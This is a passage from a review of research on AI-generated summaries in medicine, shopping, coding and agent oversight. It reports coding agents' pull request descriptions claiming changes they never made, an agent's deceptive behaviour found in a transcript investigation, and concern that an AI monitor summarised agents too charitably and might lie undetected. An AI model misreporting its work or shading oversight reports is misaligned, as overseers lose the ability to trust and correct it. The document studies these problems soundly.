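In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested whether summaries keep the information needed for a diagnosis. They trained AI models to predict heart failure from either hospital admission notes or summaries of them, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.94 with the full notes (412 words on average), 0.93 with summaries of 262 words and 0.90 with summaries of 87 words, so the summaries evidently kept most of the useful information. But a summary might more easily omit a drug allergy, which may appear in a single line, than signs of heart failure, which can appear in many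 parts of a note. The readers were also AI models, so the result doesn't show what a busy doctor would notice.

### Answering questions from a patient's record

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians review the records of the same eight heart failure patients and answer 19 questions about each, such as whether the patient had had an ultrasound scan of the heart in the past six months. The physicians had only the record for half the patients, and for the rest they also had a GPT-4o summary with references to the source notes. Two members of the research team had worked out the correct answers without a time limit.

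With the summary, physicians averaged 9.45 minutes per patient instead of 10.30, and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly instead of 88.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The experiment covered about 60 reviews, too few to show that the summaries had no effect. Assuming the reviews are independent, the published figures are compatible with anything from the summaries saving nearly three minutes per patient to adding about one minute. They are also compatible with roughly one more wrong answer per patient. Practice affected review time more than the summaries did, since physicians averaged 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last.

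The study's abstract gives a more favourable pair of accuracy figures, 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without. These compare questions that physicians chose to answer from the summary with questions they answered from the record. If they opened the record mainly for the harder questions, the summary would look better than it was. The same problem affects the study's finding that physicians who used the summary for more questions finished faster, since a simple case would make them more likely both to rely on the summary and to finish quickly.

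When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The share was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures but only 27.6% for questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm a fact that appears in a summary than to trust that a missing fact is also missing from the record. The physicians were right to be careful, because a summary that mentions no bad reaction to a drug may have left one out. But a physician who has to search the record to check saves little time.

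Seven of the eight physicians still believed the summaries would save them time. Verma and colleagues argue that the questionnaire may understate the benefit, because physicians at work have to remember what to look for and often return to the same record several times. But the researchers had built the summaries around a checklist of heart failure details and then asked about that kind of detail. A physician admitting a real patient also has to notice problems that are not on a checklist.

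### Time in ordinary clinics

In November 2024, NYU Langone Health in New York gave 22 volunteer clinicians a tool that showed a short summary of earlier notes when they opened a patient's chart. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, compared the chart review time that the record system logged in the three months before and after. Among the 17 clinicians with complete data, review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. The change was not statistically significant, and six of the clinicians took longer than before.

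Nearly all the saving came from clinicians who had previously spent more than 3.4 minutes per visit. They saved an average of 49 seconds, while the others saved one second. Slow readers may well have more to gain from a summary. But a clinician who happens to see complicated patients for three months will look slow in that period and faster in the next, with or without a new tool. The study had no control group that could separate the two explanations.

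Just over half of the clinicians said the summaries saved them time, and about a third said their overall efficiency improved. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a similar mismatch among users of a summary tool in radiation oncology. They estimated that it saved them a combined total of about 560 minutes a day, but their estimates did not consistently correspond to shorter chart review.

Five of the 22 clinicians at NYU Langone reported sometimes skipping the full notes because they had the summary. Skipping the notes can save the most time, but it is safe only if they contain nothing else that matters, and the study did not measure the clinicians' decisions. Users gave feedback on 444 summaries and reported inaccurate or invented information in 13 of them, although in several of these cases the user had misread. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking drugs to prevent blood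 clots, and a clinician who had skipped the notes might have had no reason to doubt it.

### Measuring time and quality together

The best evidence that a tool can save time without lowering quality comes from Duke University's health system. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, a tool that searches a patient's whole record to respond to a specific request and links to the evidence. Twenty clinicians and other staff in seven specialties each completed ten cases, with tasks such as preparing a cancer patient's details for a meeting of specialists. They used Scout for five cases and the record alone for the other five, in random order, and were told to verify Scout's work.

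The average time fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, even counting the time participants spent writing requests and waiting for answers. Senior physicians then scored the completed work from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness. It also scored 0.20 points higher for accuracy and 0.05 higher for relevance, but those two differences could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out a drop of more than half a point, and it did so on all three scores.

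Participants rated their own performance about five points worse on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, perhaps because people feel more familiar with material they have found themselves. The mismatch was reversed in the programming experiment described earlier, where people with an AI assistant did worse work but were more confident in it.

There are still reasons for caution. The physicians who scored the work had also written the tasks, and Duke built the tool it was testing. Rare, serious errors also have little effect on average scores. With 100 cases in each condition, one piece of work that dropped from 8 points to 0 would lower the average by only 0.08. The trial also did not follow the decisions that clinicians later made about patients.

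Duke opened Scout to all its trained physicians in July 2026. In *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload* (Becker's Hospital Review), the health system's chief digital officer describes Scout's summaries as "as good or better than our senior clinicians". The trial doesn't establish that, because it compared the same people working with and without Scout, and only seven of the 20 were senior physicians.

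A larger trial is unlikely to settle how summaries affect decisions either. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a trial registration, describes a plan to randomly assign 284 outpatient physicians to AI chart summaries or usual care. The main outcome is how demanding the physicians say their work is, and time is only an exploratory outcome.

### Drafting a summary and deciding with one

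Part of the time saved at Duke may have been writing time. Participants had to fill in a structured form, and Scout can produce its answer in whatever format the user requests, while someone working from the record alone has to find the information and then write it up.

Many of the successes cited for AI medical summaries involve drafting, so they provide little evidence about review. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital, in which an AI tool worked overnight to draft discharge summaries, the accounts of a hospital stay that doctors write when a patient leaves. Physicians used some of the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. Five of the seven physicians measured saved up to 2.9 minutes on their typical documentation time, which was not statistically significant, but two-thirds of physicians felt that the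 tool saved them time. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The physicians in that pilot assessed 100 summaries in detail and judged 88% to have no potential for harm, but they were checking drafts about their own patients. The most common fault was missing information, in 25% of cases, and many of the missing items were events that happened after the tool wrote its draft. A doctor who had seen the patient that morning could add these from memory, but a family doctor who receives the summary a week later has only the text and would not know that anything was missing.

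AI scribes draft a clinician's notes of an appointment. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation. The clinicians had been at the appointments, so they could check the draft against their memory.

The same difference applies to code. An engineer who has worked with an agent all morning can correct its description of the change, much as a doctor corrects a discharge summary. A colleague who opens the pull request without that background is more like the family doctor who receives the summary, and the drafting studies don't cover this kind of reader. Tools such as *CARE* (2026), which flags possible omissions in clinical summaries, are meant to help such readers.

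### Outside medicine

An early government trial also assessed summary quality rather than decisions. In 2024, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, had Amazon Web Services test whether a model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model was Meta's Llama2-70B, and ASIC staff did the same task with the same instructions (Riotact, 2024). Reviewers who did not know AI was involved scored the human summaries at 81% and the AI summaries at 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The model was particularly bad at finding references to ASIC in long documents.

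This result mostly reflects the performance of one model, Llama2, though headlines treated it as a verdict on AI summaries in general. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, who generated their summaries at around the same time, GPT-4 came close to the GPs, although the documents and scoring were also different. ACS's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* notes Amazon's own warning that other models might perform differently, and the models now in use are far more capable than Llama2.

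An experiment on shopping shows more clearly what happens when the AI text is wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine that returned links, and others used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

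People using the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine. On four routine choices, the two groups were right about equally often (95% with the AI tool and 92% with the search engine, not a significant difference). On the fifth, the model tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of down. People using the search engine chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 47% for those using the AI tool, which is about the same as guessing.

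Almost no one in the AI group checked the AI's answers. Thirty of its 51 members asked only one question about the last pair of cars, and all 23 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car. Yet the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

The harm depends on how often such errors occur. If one choice in ten were like the fifth, using the AI tool for a hundred choices would save about 180 minutes and add four to five wrong decisions. By Lijo's break-even rule, the tool would be worth using only if a wrong decision did less harm than losing about 39 minutes, and buying the wrong delivery van would surely do more harm than that. Current models probably make this particular mistake less often, which would make the tool more worthwhile. It is less clear that people have become better at noticing the remaining mistakes.

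In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in red when the model, this time GPT-3, had given them a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult choice, accuracy was 26% without highlighting and 53% with it. Accuracy was 58% when the tool also marked the more probable figures in green, but the experiment was not designed to detect a difference that small.

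The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those whose first question covered the whole comparison, only 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, whether the first answer was right or wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the preceding routine choice and 15 of 31 on the difficult one. The extra questions took some time, but mostly where it was needed.

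However, the conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers chose an error that the model was likely to make with low confidence, and they gave the model the correct figures for every later question, so anyone who asked again could get the right answer. Even so, more than four in ten people with highlighting chose the wrong car. Highlighting would be much less useful for the summaries of fund filings that Ahuja tested, because the models' stated confidence there was hardly better than chance.

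## Can people check an AI agent's plans and actions through summaries?

In two small experiments, people who checked an AI agent's finished work using its trace and summaries of the trace caught only about half of the wrong answers. A redesigned summary seemed to make them faster and more confident, but they did not catch more errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports both experiments, which used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. The interface first shows a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit before the agent starts. As the agent works, the interface adds a line of text for each action, such as a search or a click. The user can watch the browser live or page through screenshots afterwards. When the user collapses a step of the plan, a short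 mid-level summary replaces the step's actions. At the end, the interface shows a final answer and a summary of the process.

A reviewer can therefore read about the same work at several levels of detail, but the agent writes nearly all of the text. If it misreports a click in one line, the summaries above that line will probably repeat the mistake, and only the screenshot will show the error.

### What people missed

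Before the two experiments, the researchers watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use the interface in its existing form. They all knew about agents but had not used this one. Each person ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or try again, so the results reflect the person and the agent working together.

| Task | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
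| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a spreadsheet | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. A look at the browser would have exposed the error.

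The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but a saving in dollars looks the same whether the agent found the prices or guessed one. Three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

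Many participants focused on the final answer, and several checked further only if something in it looked unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the summaries caused people to miss errors or kept them from missing more. Some apparent errors were also a matter of taste. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and thought five was probably enough.

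### Why a reasonable process is convincing

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

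Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also say they had too little information to tell, and could open the full trace at any time. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly reported that a requirement had been met, they still ticked that requirement in the summary, as an automatic summariser might well have done.

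People judged wrong answers correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations and 15 of 23 with the specification (counts calculated from the published percentages). With the specification, they also opened the full trace more often and took longer, averaging 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 for each of the others. The extra reading may explain part of the specification's lead. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of it. Each design was tested on its own tasks, with only two wrong answers per design, so one unusually hard task could account for most of the gap.

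When people explained their decisions in writing, their most common reason for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One person wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

In the aquarium task, for example, a flowchart might read: find the daily prices, find the price of a pass, multiply the daily total by four, subtract. A careful person would do the same, so every box looks right. But the first box hides the agent's guess at the youth price. Comparing the process with what one would have done is a good test of the method, and it did help people notice missing steps. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the people writing certain reviews had children. But the comparison does little to show whether the agent carried out each step properly.

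Supporting evidence had a similar effect. Some people accepted wrong answers because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. Several did not open all the screenshots when there was more than one.

The specification's list of assumptions addresses this problem more directly, because it can show that a price was an estimate or that the agent assumed the family lived out of state. One participant also valued it for showing what the agent had failed to find, which the other designs did not show. For the login fix, however, the requirements might be that active customers stay logged in and that tests cover expired sessions, and thirty-day sessions violate neither requirement. The reviewer would learn about the longer sessions only if they were listed among the assumptions.

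On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them verify an answer, the full trace came first.

### Faster and more confident

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and a close copy of the standard one for the other four. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

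The table gives the results, with the counts worked back from the published averages.

| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
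| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught 54% of wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, but only because people stopped rejecting right answers.

The study reports these differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary around their average. People who caught a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 and applying a correction for small samples gives 0.65. The published figure is −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

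On this scale, the time saved across all answers was small (−0.29), and the change in accuracy was smaller (0.18). The largest effect (0.85) was on people's confidence in wrong answers they had accepted.

With 12 people, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could plausibly have made people's judgements moderately worse or much better. The interval for the time taken to catch an error also includes zero. Only the interval for confidence in accepted wrong answers excludes zero, and only just (0.01 to 1.88). Even that result is weak evidence, because it compares 11 missed errors with 11 others, some of which may come from the same person, and the people and tasks may differ between the two displays. The study also made nine such comparisons, so one interval could easily exclude zero by chance.

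Twelve people are enough to show that experienced users accept wrong answers with both displays, and to collect their reasons, but not to rule out that the new interface affects how often users catch wrong answers.

If the pattern in confidence is real, though, it matters a good deal for review. With the standard display, people were clearly less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a team could have rechecked hesitant approvals to look for errors. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both, so rechecking hesitant approvals would have been little better than rechecking approvals at random.

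Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, since a wrongly ticked requirement looks the same as a correctly ticked one. Participants also tended to check the parts whose correctness was easy to judge, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

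The catch rate may be lower than 54% in everyday use. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not go to that much trouble in ordinary life. Doing the task themselves may also have hidden a difference between the displays. The researchers again wrote the requirements and highlights by hand, so an automatic version could add mistakes of its own.

### Approving the plan

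A plan summarizes work before it is done, and approving it is the earliest chance to catch a misunderstanding. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues put considerable effort into plans, partly so they would have less to review later. They agreed on the program's structure with the agent, split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. One had the agent settle the requirements, the technical specification and a list of tasks before it wrote any code.

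Reviewing an agent's plan can certainly prevent mistakes. Several of these developers also treated the approved plan as a record of what the agent then did, which is riskier. One of them described agents making an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Both decisions could be consistent with the plan, so rereading it would not reveal the conflict.

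Helping to write the plan may not make people better at judging the result either. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust. This may be because people who helped choose the steps already think the process is reasonable.

The developers had other substitutes for reading the code, some of which depend less on the agent's account than others. Test results are better evidence than a plan because they come from running the program, but they are only as good as the tests, which the agent may have written. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the test cases and could then ignore the code. Another asked the agent to diagram how data moves through a large pull request, but such a diagram is also an AI-written summary. The same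 developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the results more when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Reading all of the code was not always enough to check it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Someone who doesn't know a language well may miss errors in the source code that an expert would catch from a good summary.

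Dhanorkar and colleagues note that these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to rely on quick glances and a check of the result. A longer task gives the agent more chances to depart from the plan and may produce a trace too long for anyone to read.

### A thousand transcripts in six days

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually frank account of reviewing traces on that scale. After a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

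They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). A transcript of two million tokens is very roughly 1.5 million words, which would take more than 100 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Three people reading for twelve hours a day could have finished about two transcripts of that length.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI "analysis agents" based on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran 12 sweeps over the full set, each searching for one kind of behaviour. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read some passages themselves,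 most of them picked out by the analysis agents and a few chosen at random.

The analysis agents often managed nested groups of other agents, which adds the risks of summarising summaries. They also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

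The investigators' most convincing checks compared the AI's work with something independent of it. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages from a separate log and had an analysis agent look for the point in the transcripts where each one was written. An early version of this test, using the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI first selected, traced only three of 15 messages relevant to the incident to their authors, and a later search by OpenAI found six. The investigators concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and a repeat of the test found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the agent responsible for another six. Checking the summaries against the original transcripts would not have revealed this gap, because the missing material was not in those transcripts either.

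They also tested their estimates of when each action took place by hiding known times and predicting each one from the times around it. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds.

The investigators had no comparable test for accounts of what an agent had been trying to do. They spot-checked these accounts where they could, but a short passage often made little sense without a lot of context, and METR says they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A sweep for one kind of behaviour missed several cases that the investigators found by other means.

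Some of the errors may also have been biased in the agents' favour. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators worried that its summaries were too charitable. One summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, but it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, so relying on it would have moved them further from the truth.

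GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they say they are not confident they would have caught it if it had.

The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful reports. Nobody had that much time, and without AI they could not have attempted a similar investigation in six days. They expect some errors remain, and they are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

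## What do AI summaries leave out or misstate?

AI summaries misstate their sources and leave out important information. When clinicians have counted both kinds of error in summaries of patient records, they have found more omissions than misstatements. Omissions are also harder to find.

In the login example, the engineer can check the description's few claims against the diff and know when she has finished. To look for omissions, she has to read the whole diff, decide which changes matter, and check whether each one is in the description, so the description doesn't save her that reading.

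Whether a study finds more omissions or more misstatements may depend on whether it starts counting from the source or from the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 misstatements in 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts. It also cites an evaluation in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42% contained misstatements. Gong and colleagues, who relied largely on a formula that checks the claims in pull request descriptions, found more false claims than omissions.

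### Descriptions that do not match the code

The formula gives each pull request a score with three parts. The first, worth 40%, checks whether the changed files are of the types the description mentions, so a description that mentions tests loses points if no test file changed. The second, worth 30%, checks whether the length of the description suits the amount of code. The third, also worth 30%, checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug. Of 23,247 pull requests by coding agents, 406 (1.7%) scored low enough to count as mismatches.

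The formula doesn't measure what the code does. In the login example, the missing tests might well affect the score, but changing one setting to make sessions longer would hardly affect it.

Two of the researchers also judged 600 pull requests by hand. The published percentages imply that they found 42 clear mismatches, of which the formula had caught 23, along with 8 false alarms. Correcting the 1.7% with these figures gives different results depending on the method. Adjusting for the share of mismatches caught (0.548) and the share of false alarms gives about 2.4%. Alternatively, 19 of the 569 pull requests that the formula passed were mismatches, and if the same share applied to all those it passed in the full set, the rate would be about 4.6%. Neither figure is reliable, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover every agent, task type and range of scores, not at random. All of these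 rates also leave out descriptions that were only partly wrong.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or wholly failed to match the changes. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished text. The share of omissions is probably too low, because many of these cases were found with the formula, which detects claims without a matching file better than it detects unmentioned changes. The overall figures also largely reflect one agent, GitHub Copilot, for which false claims made up 74.0% of the mismatches. For Cursor, Devin and OpenAI Codex, omitted changes were the most common fault.

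Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in the agents, but their breakdown by agent makes this less clear.

| Agent | Mismatched pull requests | Accepted, mismatched | Accepted, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
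| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rate is about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest, a gap of 20 points instead of 52. Maintainers were still significantly less likely to accept mismatched pull requests after a statistical adjustment for agent, task type and size, so the difference isn't just due to Copilot.

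But some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), which suggests that they came across such cases. A maintainer who closes a pull request with no code in it may have no opinion of the description. Mismatched pull requests also drew slightly fewer comments than the others, when one might expect more if maintainers were objecting to false descriptions.

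The accepted pull requests may be more worrying for human review. Excluding Copilot, maintainers merged 107 changes that the formula had marked as mismatched. Some were false alarms, and in others the mismatch may have been harmless, but reviewers quite possibly missed the mismatch in the rest.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* seems more reassuring. It used language models to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were, with 1 as the maximum. On one such measure, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 and humans' averaged 0.93.

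A score like this mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same subject. The sentence "new tests cover expired sessions" would probably make the login description look similar to the login code even if the tests didn't exist. Even the lowest-scoring agent description got 0.72. Gong and colleagues tried a similar method, with a different model, to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, but only about 8% of its flags in the hand-checked sample were correct. The similarity study also covers only merged pull requests, while maintainers never merged about 72% of the mismatched pull requests that Gong and colleagues found. The study is useful for its comparison with people, which suggests that agents' descriptions are about as close to the subject of the code as human ones.

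### Where errors fall in long summaries

The position of a claim in a summary of a long document may be related to how reliable the claim is. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small AI models summarise documents of up to about 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts, broke the sentences into individual facts, and used another model to score how well the source supported each fact.

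For three of the four models, the last part of a summary was usually the least faithful to the source. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of the longest Wikipedia articles, for example, the first fifth scored 0.76 for faithfulness and the last fifth scored 0.61. The fourth model, from Mistral, showed no consistent decline. Yang and colleagues suspect that, as a summary gets longer, a model draws more on the text it has already written and less on the source. Summarising the document in pieces and merging the results almost removed the decline, although repeated summarising can introduce its own errors.

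The scoring method may exaggerate the drop in accuracy toward the end of summaries. It compares each fact with one source sentence at a time, so a correct claim that combines several sentences can score badly, and closing sentences often combine material. However, human-written summaries of news articles did not show the same drop. The models tested were also small ones from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different now. Still, a reviewer who spot-checks only the first few claims may be checking the most reliable part of the summary.

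Summaries may also leave out more of a source's later material, though the evidence is weaker and suggests at most a mild tendency. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or end. The average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the end.

AI summaries seem more likely to miss fine details than broad themes. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. They gave AI models entire novels, most of them published too recently to be in the models' training data, and asked for summaries that answered specific questions. They then checked which themes, supporting ideas and fine details each summary included. The models had the most trouble with fine details,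 even though the question told them what to look for. A general summary has no such question to guide it, and the most important thing for a reviewer to know is often a detail, such as a changed number in a settings file.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Leaving out qualifications can also make a summary wrong. One medical abstract reported that either of two once-weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An AI summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a general claim about safety.

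In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that extended a conclusion from the people studied to a whole category, restated a past result as a present-tense fact ("did not result in" became "does not significantly increase"), or turned a finding into a recommendation.

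Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the corresponding AI summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
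| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models' summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, and they tested only one such prompt, so another wording might work better. Summaries generated at a lower temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random, had far fewer broad conclusions. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, though all ten date from early 2025 or before.

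Expert human summarisers did much better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries, though the ratio of frequencies is smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would have.

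Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original wording and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" therefore counts against a summary even if the evidence is strong, and many of these changes would probably do no harm. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that AI models rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or scientists did, which may lead the models to state results without enough qualification.

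A spot check can easily miss errors of this kind. A reader who looks up the claim about dulaglutide will find a sentence saying that the drug worked, and may stop there. To find the error, she has to compare the conditions as well as the main point. Similarly, the login description says that the timer restarts whenever the customer clicks. If the code does this only on the account page, the engineer would find a timer that restarts after a click and might well be satisfied.

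### Detecting omissions with CARE

Software can help find omissions, but it needs a way to decide what is important. *CARE*, a system for medical summaries, sets its standards using example documents with known omissions. In the published tests, GPT-5 labels these examples by marking whether each source sentence is important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the AI summary covers it. An important sentence that the AI summary does not cover counts as an omission.

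For each new document, a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates every source sentence five times each for importance and coverage. CARE averages the ratings and shows the reviewer every sentence that scores above one threshold for importance and another for being missing from the summary. For one doctor's conversation with a patient, the AI summary left out some reassurance about past operations and the doctor's statement that there were no vision problems. CARE flagged six of the conversation's 38 turns, including both omissions.

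The difficulty is in setting the thresholds. If they are too low, the reviewer has to read nearly everything, and if they are too high, she misses omissions. CARE measures the harm in each document as a fraction:

loss = omissions not shown / all omissions

If a record has ten omissions and CARE shows eight, the loss is 20%. CARE tests pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the pair that shows every sentence. For each pair, it tests whether the example documents give strong enough evidence that the average loss is at most 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails and, among those that passed, uses the pair that shows the fewest sentences. The fixed order matters because some of the 441 pairs would look good by luck, and CARE might choose one of them if it could pick freely.

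The test also requires at least 19 examples. If the true average loss were 15%, the chance of seeing no loss in *n* documents could be as high as 0.85ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* is 19 or more. With fewer examples, CARE shows the whole source.

The resulting guarantee is called *conformal*, after a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to limit error rates. With 95% confidence, the average share of omissions that CARE does not show is at most 15%. This average is taken over documents similar to the labelled examples, so the share for a single document can be higher. Documents with no omissions count as 0%, which lowers the average. In the three sets of long documents, 56% to 94% of documents still had at least one omission that CARE did not show.

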